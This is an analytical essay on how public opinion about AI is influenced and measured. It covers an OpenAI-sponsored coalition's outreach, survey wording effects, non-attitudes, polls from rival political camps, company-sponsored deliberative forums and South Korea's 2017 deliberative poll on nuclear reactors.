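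OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a filing with the state of California, shows that the coalition's legal name included the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But few charities look up such filings before answering an email. The San Francisco Standard reported, according to Mysterium VPN, that the emails in February called the effort "sponsored by Common Sense" and mentioned OpenAI only in the small print of an attached flyer. The coalition's website did not mention OpenAI. One non-profit leader told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading" and that learning the truth gave them "a very grimy feeling" (Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*). Some of the press was confused too. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When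 Using Artificial Intelligence*, although OpenAI's lawyers had founded it.

Two of the 14 organisations listed at the launch left when they learned about OpenAI's role, so the coalition had probably induced their support. They may have left to protect their reputations rather than because they had changed their minds about child safety, but either way they would not have joined if they had known. The other 12 are harder to classify. Some may have known from the start, and others may have thought the policy was good whoever paid for it. Child-safety and civil-society groups outside the coalition disagreed, and signed a letter with EPIC (2026), a privacy group, asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. EPIC objected that the measure would limit families' ability to sue.

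Critics have made a similar complaint about money for AI safety. In 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said this drew policymakers' attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from present harms, and that the resulting rules could benefit established companies such as Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Horizon denied pursuing particular policies.

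Open Philanthropy published its grants, but a busy legislator could overlook them, just as charities had overlooked the coalition's sponsor, which was also on the public record. The research on agendas applies here too. A foundation that pays many people to think about catastrophic risk will get many careful papers about it, and a legislator who counts those papers may overestimate how many experts became concerned independently. Whether such donors also created the public's demand for AI rules is a separate question.

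### AI in the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that news coverage matters most for technologies people have little experience of. Critics of the industry say reporters mostly repeat what companies tell them, while people who work in it complain of relentless stories about killer robots.

The first complaint has been studied for longer. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60 percent of articles on AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33 percent of the distinct sources, almost twice the share from universities. This fits Herman and Chomsky's account, which lists reliance on business sources as one of its five filters. A review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", although most of this work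 predates the surge in coverage after ChatGPT.

More recent evidence is less favourable to the critics. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared regions and found that North American stories about AI put disproportionate weight on caution. Adjusting for the general tone of the writing removed much of the difference, and North American news was also more negative in articles that were not mainly about AI. North American reporters may therefore be treating AI much as they treat other subjects. In China, by contrast, state-aligned media almost never framed AI as a risk, according to a study cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025).

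That review overstates how much the *New York Times*'s coverage of AI changed between 1986 and 2016, saying that it moved from largely optimistic to more critical. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who did the research, reported that the coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but that particular worries, such as losing control of AI, had grown.

Neither kind of count measures whether reporters checked anything. A company can be the source of a story that damages it, and a frightening article can be uncritical if it repeats a company's own warnings about how powerful its next model will be. In 2014, *Fortune* took Holmes's word about her machines. The following year, John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* got the story right with help from people who had worked in the laboratory. Holmes and Balwani identified three former employees as his likely sources, and Holmes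 threatened them with lawsuits. If the threats had worked, Mattis and Walgreens might have kept believing her for much longer.

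## What opinion polls on AI measure

Legislators who want to know what the public thinks, and not just what a company's allies think, usually look at polls, but polls on AI seem to contradict one another. In May 2026, Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light regulation, released a poll in which 52 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact and 36 percent a negative one, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). In a university survey about two months earlier, only 17 percent expected a positive impact and 42 percent a negative one, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Pollsters can produce a gap that wide without faking answers, by changing the question, the answer choices or the people they ask. Some respondents also have no opinion until they are asked, and come up with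 one on the spot.

### Opinions made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) reported that on some issues many people changed sides, but about as many in each direction, so the totals hardly moved. Answers given four years apart were typically correlated about as strongly as answers given two years apart, whereas the correlation should have weakened over time if people had been slowly changing their minds. Converse showed that such data could fit a model in which some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else picked an answer at random each time. In a 1970 essay he called these unstable answers *non-attitudes*. The term now covers any survey answer that someone without an opinion makes up on the spot.

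In this model, only half of the people who guess visibly change sides. Suppose a question has two equally popular answers, and 20 percent of respondents switch between interviews. Someone who guesses both times gives the same answer half the time, so another 20 percent were also guessing but repeated their answer. That makes 40 percent with no opinion, although anyone who saw only one of the interviews would think the public had made up its mind. Zaller's more charitable interpretation of the same evidence is that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind.

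A quicker way to detect non-attitudes is to ask about something that does not exist. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which they had invented, and a substantial number gave an opinion. YouGov repeated the experiment in Britain, where 9 percent wanted to repeal the act and 9 percent did not, according to Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* Those answers cancelled out, but a hint about which side to take can stop that from happening. In an American version, the pollsters told people that President Obama wanted to repeal the act. Republicans were then more than ten times as likely as Democrats to disagree with him, according to The Huffington Post's *Americans Want To Repeal What?*

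In early 2026, 78 percent of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a check much like Converse's, because 1,241 people took the survey twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 no connection. The correlation for how often they used AI was 0.66, so their opinions about its impact were nearly as stable as their reports of their own use. The 0.64 slightly overstates stability because it leaves out people who answered "not sure", and separating guesses from real changes of mind would require a third interview.

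Many more people had no opinion on narrower questions. While 9 percent were unsure about AI's overall impact, 30 percent were unsure how it would affect competition with China, and 33 percent did not know whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation. A poll on the details of an AI bill is therefore likely to collect many more non-attitudes than a poll on AI in general.

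### What the choice of answers does

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser of the website Our World in Data compared question wordings in surveys by Pew, Gallup, Annenberg, Quinnipiac and Ipsos. All five chose their participants at random, and Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. The table shows four of the surveys, and Gallup's negative figure comes from Semafor.

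| Survey, 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about AI's growing use in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | Whether AI does more harm or good | nearly 40% | 9% | about half |
| Annenberg, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | none |

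In the Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent "extremely good".

The negative side was larger in every survey, but its lead ranged from more than five to one in Pew's to less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Much of that difference probably arises because Pew offered a middle answer and Quinnipiac didn't. The two questions measured only roughly the same thing, but if they were equivalent, removing the middle answer would add 25 points to the positive side and only 3 to the negative. People who like AI on balance but have reservations seem to choose "equally concerned and excited" when they can. Pew's 9 percent who are mainly excited therefore understates how many people see more good than harm, while its 52 percent who are mainly concerned is fairly close to the share who see more harm than good.

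Roser's "no matter how you ask" slightly overstates the case, because some online polls with milder questions find opinion about evenly split. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 44 percent optimistic about AI's development and 41 percent pessimistic. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46 percent viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably. But in the same Blue Rose poll, 57 percent said AI was moving too fast, and 69 percent expected AI smarter than humans to be harmful. A campaign can make the public look evenly divided or alarmed by choosing which of these figures to quote.

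Poll results are more consistent on the speed of AI development. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) put the figure for all adults at 64 percent.

When a poll makes people choose between two policies, support for one depends as much on the alternative as on the policy itself. The AI Policy Institute, a polling group that favours regulation, asked likely voters about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66 percent to 21. Campaigners for and against the ban could therefore quote very different levels of support, both accurate, by leaving out the alternative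 voters were offered.

Research reviewed in *Effect of Contextual Information on Survey Response* (2023) has repeatedly found that earlier questions can also affect later answers. In *Two new polls show learning about Trump's policies moves public opinion*, Morris describes a YouGov experiment on immigration enforcement in which changing the order of the questions shifted opinion, even though respondents got no new information. The questions apparently reminded them of things they already knew.

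### Polls from the two camps

The table compares the Leading the Future poll with Annenberg's first survey and with the AI Policy Institute's poll.

| | Leading the Future, May 2026 | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Super PAC that wants light regulation | University research centre | Group that favours regulation |
| Sample | 1,000 registered voters, online | 1,330 adult citizens from a randomly recruited panel | 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels |
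| Question | AI's expected impact (Axios did not print the wording) | AI's impact on the US over ten years | "More excited" about AI's growth or "more concerned about the risks" |
| Positive | 52% | 17% | 18% |
| Negative | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Neither, or not sure | 12% | 41% | 25% |

Leading the Future's question evidently left people less room to say "both" or "I don't know", but that can't fully explain why its results differed from Annenberg's. Removing a middle answer should increase both the positive and negative shares, yet Leading the Future's negative share was smaller than Annenberg's. Getting from Annenberg's result to Leading the Future's would require nearly everyone in the middle group to choose the positive answer and some pessimists to change their minds.

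The kind of sample doesn't explain it either. Leading the Future's pollster, RMG Research, had surveyed another 1,000 registered voters online in March. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) shows that 39 percent thought AI programs such as ChatGPT were good for America and as many thought they were bad. Opinion is unlikely to have improved by 13 points in two months, since Annenberg found almost no change between March and the summer. The wording of the May question, or the questions before it, is a more likely cause.

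A sponsor can also commission several polls and release the one it likes best. If ten unbiased polls of 1,000 people each ask the same question, the highest result will be only about 2.4 points above the true figure on average. Asking a different question in each poll could raise the highest result far more. There is no evidence that Leading the Future did this, but outsiders can rule it out only if a sponsor discloses every question it asked.

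The AI Policy Institute published all its questions, so anyone can see where the wording is biased. In its most striking result, voters preferred mandatory safety measures to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. The wording of that question in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) mentions bioweapons and AI that evades human control but gives no argument against safety measures, although the institute says it included the counterargument. Three other questions on government testing and review did include the opponents' case, and support ranged from 59 to 71 percent.

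The institute also asked people to agree or disagree with one-sided statements. One said that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Eighty-four percent agreed, but a person who doubts the risk has no good way to answer, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they answered 13 questions about AI policy, many naming dangers such as cyberattacks, before the institute asked whether they were excited or concerned.

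Even so, better surveys support the institute's main conclusion. Annenberg found that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent thought it had done too much. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The wording of RMG's March poll favored the other side, asking whether light regulation was a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China take the lead. Light regulation still worried more people, by 43 percent to 33. The AI Policy Institute probably exaggerates the size of a real majority, but Leading the Future's result points in the opposite direction from the random-sample surveys.

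Some polls from the pro-regulation side deserve less credit than others. ARI (2026), for example, asked Republican voters about President Trump forcing China to accept American rules on AI, including "making sure terrorists can't use AI to launch cyberattacks". Almost anyone would probably say yes to that, so a large majority in favour would be weak evidence of support for AI regulation.

Opt-in panels seem to be least reliable for young people. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. Napolitan News Service (2025) also found younger voters the most optimistic. Annenberg's random sample shows the reverse, with 47 percent of people under 30 expecting a negative impact, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. Roser reports that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed in an opt-in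 poll that the Holocaust is a myth, but 3 percent did when Pew put the same question to its random sample.

### When Americans became worried

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned.

| Date | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
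| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Nearly all the change came in the eight months after December 2022. Pew's rewording of the question does not explain it, because that happened between 2021 and 2022, when the answers barely changed.

Concern about AI had already reached its present level two years before Leading the Future and its rival Public First existed, so neither their advertising nor a backlash against the industry's election spending can have created it. Earlier persuasion may have contributed to it. In the few months after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, millions of people tried it, news coverage surged, and prominent researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction. Pew's figures can't separate these causes, but the researchers, at least, gave their warnings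 openly and under their own names.

Later campaigns may have changed opinion even though the line has been flat since 2023. Two campaigns can cancel each other out, and a person who goes from slightly worried to very worried gives Pew the same answer both times. The share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good did rise, from 31 percent to nearly 40 in Gallup's latest survey, and the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 in Pew's June 2026 survey. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reported that by October more people worried that AI was moving too fast, and that far more expected it to harm the environment and schools. If recent campaigns have changed opinion, they most likely did so on specific worries like these.

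A single poll can also catch a brief swing. In Navigator's polls, Republicans' net favourability towards AI (the favourable share minus the unfavourable share) was +17 points in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in October. Support in October was little changed from the previous December, although a comparison with September alone would suggest a surge of enthusiasm.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Online samples in poorer countries tend to contain too many educated city dwellers, which may exaggerate the difference. But if the difference is real, people's reactions to AI depend partly on things other than the technology itself, such as what they hear about it and what they expect it to do to their jobs.

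### What people picture when they hear "AI"

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research firm Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20 percent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of fitness trackers, search engines or something futuristic.

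The larger difference was between people who had considered only their own use of AI and the 36 percent who had also considered its effects on society. In the first group, 62 percent saw more benefits and 10 percent disagreed. In the second, 31 percent saw more benefits and 39 percent disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. That goes too far, because people who already dislike AI may be more likely to mention society when asked to explain their answers. A better test would ask a random half of the sample about their own lives and the other half about the country. Quinnipiac's question is some evidence against the theory, since it asks about people's day-to-day lives and a majority still answer "more harm".

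Americans' attitudes to AI vary with its use. In Annenberg's surveys, 57 percent expected it to be good for medical research and 16 percent expected it to be bad. For privacy, 6 percent expected good effects and 69 percent expected bad ones. A sponsor who asks about medicine first has a good chance of making AI in general look popular.

Polls on the people who run AI companies have a similar problem. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in "the leaders of AI companies", and 24 percent had some or a lot. But 65 percent of Navigator's respondents were not familiar with OpenAI's Sam Altman, and 83 percent were not familiar with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. If both polls are right, at least 39 percent of Americans distrust AI's leaders without being familiar with Altman, because 74 and 65 add up to 139. They may be thinking of Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, who are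 much better known and whom most Americans dislike. Or they may distrust big companies in general, which is a real and perhaps sensible opinion. Either way, the 74 percent reflects distrust of the industry and can't fairly be cited as a judgement on Altman's honesty.

People may also hold an alarming opinion without giving it much weight. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of the 27 percent may have been guessing or exaggerating, while others may believe it but see nothing a politician could do about it.

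### What knowledge and use can explain

Supporters of AI companies often say that people fear AI because they don't know it. Leading the Future, for instance, believes that wider use will counter the pessimism in the polls, Axios reported. Annenberg's summer 2026 survey seems to support this.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect a positive impact | Expect a negative impact | Say the government has regulated too little |
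|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 54% | 71% |
| Light | 14% | 40% | 70% |
| Heavy | 29% | 29% | 63% |

Heavy users were much less pessimistic than non-users, but nearly two-thirds of them still wanted more regulation, so liking a product apparently does not stop people from wanting its maker regulated.

The figures also don't show that using AI makes people like it, because people who already like AI have more reason to use it. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened. If use were the main cause of favorable views, opinion should have improved as more people took it up.

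The same problem affects any comparison of people who know a lot with people who know little. Suppose a city has 500 technology enthusiasts, of whom 80 percent favour driverless taxis, and 500 sceptics, of whom 20 percent do. Reading about the taxis changes nobody's mind, but 80 percent of the enthusiasts have read up on them and only 20 percent of the sceptics have. A pollster would find 68 percent support among the well informed (340 out of 500) and 32 percent among everyone else (160 out of 500). If everyone in the city read up on the taxis, support would still be 50 percent, so the taxi company would be wrong to attribute the 36-point gap to ignorance.

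Pollsters can adjust for age, education and other things they have measured, but nobody measures every reason some people read about AI and others don't. Experts are an extreme case. Second Raven cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that 73 percent of experts expected AI to be good for jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. The experts know far more about AI, but they also chose to work on it, and many earn their living from it.

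To find out how the facts would affect public opinion, researchers have to give those facts to people who did not seek them out, for example by briefing survey respondents before asking their opinions.

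## What people think after hearing both sides

Researchers have two main ways to brief a sample of the public. A *deliberative poll* takes a weekend or longer, while a *public consultation survey* takes about 20 minutes. Researchers can also use ordinary survey data to calculate what people would think if they knew more, without briefing anyone.

### The deliberative poll

The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. In October 2023 his laboratory at Stanford University ran one with Meta, the owner of Facebook, on how AI chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the steps:

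1. **Recruit.** The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About 5,500 said they were interested in online discussions.
2. **Divide.** The organisers invited 3,974 of these volunteers and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, which would only answer surveys. They made the split at random, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026).
3. **Brief.** Participants received background material, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. An advisory committee had vetted it.
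4. **Discuss.** They met in small groups by video. Software ran the queue of speakers, nudged quiet people to talk and stepped in if anyone was rude.
5. **Question.** Each group drew up questions, and panels of experts who disagreed with one another answered them.
6. **Ask again.** Participants and controls both took a second survey.

Among American participants, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. The rise was largest in Spain, from 65.8 to 74.6 percent. These figures only compare opinions before and after the weekend, so its actual effect may have been larger or smaller. The study included a control group because opinions can change for other reasons. If the share had also risen by 2 points among the American controls (an invented figure), the weekend would account for only 2.6 of the 4.6 points.

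Even a perfect control group can't show *why* the event changed anyone's mind. People who enjoy a weekend of talking about chatbots, and rate it at least 8 out of 10, may come to like chatbots a little more whatever the briefing contained. But participants also absorbed criticism of chatbots. Across the four countries, the statement that gained the most agreement was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

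Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative", which seems too generous. Only 39 percent of the people invited took part, while 74 percent of the controls completed the second survey, so the two groups were no longer quite random halves of the volunteers. Of the American participants, 59.5 percent had already used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas Pew found in July of that year that 18 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The organisers adjusted their results for age, sex and education, but that doesn't correct for an unusual interest in chatbots.

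Hewitt and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, note that deliberative polls often change average opinion substantially and that participants usually learn something measurable. The polls can also bring political opponents closer together on complicated policy questions, though not on symbolic ones that have become part of people's identity. An opinion that doesn't change is also informative, because the person has now heard the case against it.

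In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, which regulated algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the national sample had 202 participants and 273 controls, and the Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls. These groups are small, so on a question that splits people evenly, the national participants would have to differ from their controls by about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the Coloradans by about 18. Comparing each person's answers before and after narrows these margins. The poll could therefore detect a large change of mind among Americans in general, but it was much less able to detect one among Coloradans, whose law was under discussion. It did not cover generative AI,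 the kind behind ChatGPT, because the law was about predictive algorithms.

### The public consultation survey

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation includes a briefing and a debate in an online questionnaire. In July and August 2025 it asked 1,202 American adults about six proposals for regulating AI. According to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the text to check that it was accurate and balanced and contained the strongest arguments.

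The first proposal would require new AI programs to pass a test before anyone could use them for decisions with a large effect on people's lives, such as who gets a loan. The government or a government-approved independent body would run the test. Respondents read a description, then five arguments in favour and five against, alternating between the two sides, and rated each argument. In the end, 79 percent supported the proposal, including 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats. Similarly, 78 percent supported a proposal to let the government audit such programs once they were in use.

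The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents found each argument convincing, whether it was for or against testing. Each argument for testing convinced between 77 and 84 percent of them, and each argument against convinced between 59 and 69 percent. The most convincing opposing argument was that federal bureaucrats could slip their own biases into the tests. The first argument in favour convinced 83 percent and the first against convinced 60 percent, so at least 43 percent must have found both convincing. This could mean that people were weighing a real trade-off, or that they tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding argument. The share who found an argument *very* convincing separates the two sides better, at 33 to 47 percent for the arguments in favour and 19 to 25 percent for those against.

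The questionnaire was not perfectly balanced. Before seeing any arguments, respondents read that the tests would be similar to the government's testing of new drugs. That comparison is an argument for the proposal, and an opponent would dispute it. The case in favour also included vivid examples, such as a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, while the case against was mostly general. That may reflect the available evidence, since nobody can point to a useful product that a law would have prevented. The audit question had no arguments of its own, although respondents had just read ten on a very similar subject. Still, it would take a lot of bias to turn minority support into 79 percent.

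A follow-up gives some idea of how much the briefing mattered. In February 2026 the programme put several of the proposals to 2,509 adults, apparently as short questions without the briefing or the arguments (Program for Public Consultation, *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 2026).

| Proposal | Support after briefing and arguments, 2025 | Support in the follow-up, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 79% | 78% |
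| Audits of programs in use | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) | 80% | 86% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 79% |

The two columns differ by no more than 6 points, and neither is consistently higher. The wording changed a little and six months had passed, so this isn't an experiment. But if these opinions were shallow, support in the first column should be much lower after the briefing. Five arguments about the costs of AI regulation had little effect, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Americans support it only because nobody has told them the costs.

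The sample is the weaker part of the evidence, because both surveys used opt-in panels with response rates of about 8 percent, and such panels have given misleading results for young people. Another limitation is that the 2025 questions about tests and audits covered AI that makes decisions for banks, employers and insurers, not how fast companies should develop frontier AI. In the follow-up, 77 percent supported an international treaty to regulate "large-scale AI programs", which is closer to that subject.

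### Calculating informed opinion

Larry Bartels introduced the third method in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), a study of American presidential elections, and the political scientist Scott Althaus applied it to policy questions two years later. They started from ordinary surveys that recorded people's opinions, their backgrounds and their scores on a test of political knowledge. In its simplest form, the method divides the public into groups with similar backgrounds and assumes that everyone in a group would think as its best-informed members do:

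informed support = sum over groups of (group's share of the public × support among its well-informed members)

Suppose 1,000 residents have opinions about driverless taxis, and that the only background that matters is whether they cycle.

| Group | Well informed | Support among them | Poorly informed | Support among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cyclists | 50 | 20% | 350 | 60% |
| 600 others | 250 | 80% | 350 | 60% |

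An ordinary poll would find 10 + 210 + 200 + 210 = 630 supporters, or 63 percent. If all 400 cyclists thought like the well-informed cyclists, 80 would be in favour, and if the other 600 residents thought like the well-informed non-cyclists, 480 would be. That makes 560, or 56 percent, so better information would *lower* support by 7 points. The taxi company might wrongly conclude that information raises support, because 70 percent of the 300 well-informed residents are in favour, but few of those residents are cyclists. Real studies apply the same principle using a regression equation with many characteristics at once, such as age, income, education and religion.

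Bartels estimated that between 1972 and 1992, presidents running for re-election did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better. Individual voters' errors were larger, averaging about 10 points, but many cancelled out. Althaus found that simulated informed opinion on policy often differed from the polls by several points, and sometimes the majority changed sides.

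The method mainly assumes that well-informed and poorly informed people with the same measured background differ only in what they know. If the non-cyclists who read up on the taxis are the ones who love gadgets, the other 350 would not end up at 80 percent however much they read. The knowledge tests are another weakness because they mostly cover politics in general, and someone who can name the chief justice may know nothing about AI.

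The calculation also cannot detect support that depends on information being kept secret, because even the best-informed residents have not seen the results of the taxi company's tests at dusk.

### Who sets the agenda

Suppose a council invites 200 residents to spend a weekend discussing where a company's driverless taxis should stop and how they should signal to cyclists. The briefing is fair, both sides send experts, and the residents write sensible recommendations. The company could then truthfully announce that an informed public had helped design its service, even though nobody had asked the public whether it wanted the taxis.

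This is the main objection to the deliberations that AI companies sponsor. In the largest joint one so far, the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated on it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives its guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both presuppose that companies will build agents and that people will use them. The problem is that the forum took up the industry's own questions. Before the event, the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* described the subject as "complex questions the AI industry is considering".

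Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. These findings are useful to product designers and probably better evidence than a focus group would have produced, but they are not evidence that an informed public supports building more capable agents or building them at the present speed. About half of American voters considered that speed too fast in 2026.

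Other events follow a similar pattern. Meta's 2023 forum asked what principles should guide chatbots, and Meta chose the four countries. A later forum, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*, asked 550 people about privacy and user controls for wearable AI devices, which Meta sells. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also commissioned deliberative projects, according to Malkin and Alnemr's *big tech driven deliberative projects*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists the concentration of deliberative infrastructure in private hands among the risks of using AI in this field. The organisers themselves have argued that the public's ethical concerns could lose out to competition and profit when large companies lead AI development (Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*), so a company under those pressures is an awkward sponsor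 for a forum meant to correct for them.

As a safeguard, academics and civil-society groups checked the Industry-Wide Forum's briefing for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions. But one of the groups that vetted the briefing, the Collective Intelligence Project, also advised the forum. There is no sign that this biased the briefing, but a reviewer with no other role would be more convincing. Participants can also write their own questions for the experts, which is a better protection because a group that wants to know why anyone is building agents can ask. Its members still can't vote on the answer unless the second survey includes the question.

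The Maryland programme takes its proposals mostly from bills in Congress and from international bodies, which keeps companies from choosing the subject. But this biases the selection against ideas that no legislator has proposed. The follow-up also reused questions because they had previously won support from both parties, so its long list of agreements exaggerates how much Americans agree about policy in general.

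Another remedy is to have opposing sides write the questions together. SB 1047 was a California bill on safety rules for developers of large AI models. While the state was considering it, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, worked out the wording of a poll with an economist who opposed the bill. More than six in ten voters supported the bill, according to the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*. The same approach would work for a deliberation if a company's critics could set, say, a third of the questions on the agenda.

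### South Korea's unfinished reactors

In 2017 the South Korean government asked a panel of citizens whether two nuclear reactors should be built at all, a kind of question the company forums left out. President Moon Jae-in had promised to phase out nuclear power, and he halted work on the reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were nearly 30 percent complete and had already cost about $1.4 billion. After protests, he agreed to let a deliberative poll advise him.

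According to Participedia, the organisers surveyed 20,000 people and randomly chose 500 of the 5,981 who were willing to take part, matching the country's mix of ages, sexes and opinions on the reactors. Participants got a 70-page book in which each side had written its own chapter, and a random half of the copies had the two chapters in reverse order. Experts checked only the numerical claims. After 11 video lectures and about a month of study, 471 participants spent three days in October hearing presentations, talking in groups of nine or ten, and questioning both sides.

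They voted by 59.5 percent to 40.5 percent to finish the reactors (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). But 53.2 percent also wanted the country to use less nuclear power, while 35.5 percent wanted to keep its use the same and 9.7 percent wanted to increase it. A yes-or-no referendum on the two reactors could not have shown that many people held both views. Moon accepted the result even though it went against his election promise, which is strong evidence that his government had not successfully rigged the process.

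The deliberation mostly led undecided members to take a side. According to the commission's own report, about 36 percent of the panel were undecided at the start and only 3 percent at the end. Among members who took a side, 57.0 percent wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3 percent after the study materials, and 59.2 percent after the three-day meeting (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*). Both sides therefore gained supporters, in much the same proportion as before. The head of the commission described the change slightly differently, saying that members had become increasingly convinced that construction should resume.

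Participants said an hour was too short for nine or ten people to have a proper discussion, and The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) argued that the process had paid too little attention to people living near the plant.

Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, raised a more technical problem, recency bias. In the final survey, participants could write down what the government should do next. Measures to help local people came up 189 times, more than anything except nuclear power and renewable energy, although the earlier materials had barely mentioned residents' relocation or compensation. The opponents' last presentation, just before the survey, had described ruined lives near nuclear plants. It did not win them the vote, but Kim and Yim attributed these answers to it. That is plausible, but participants may also have learned something that the organisers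 should have told them earlier.

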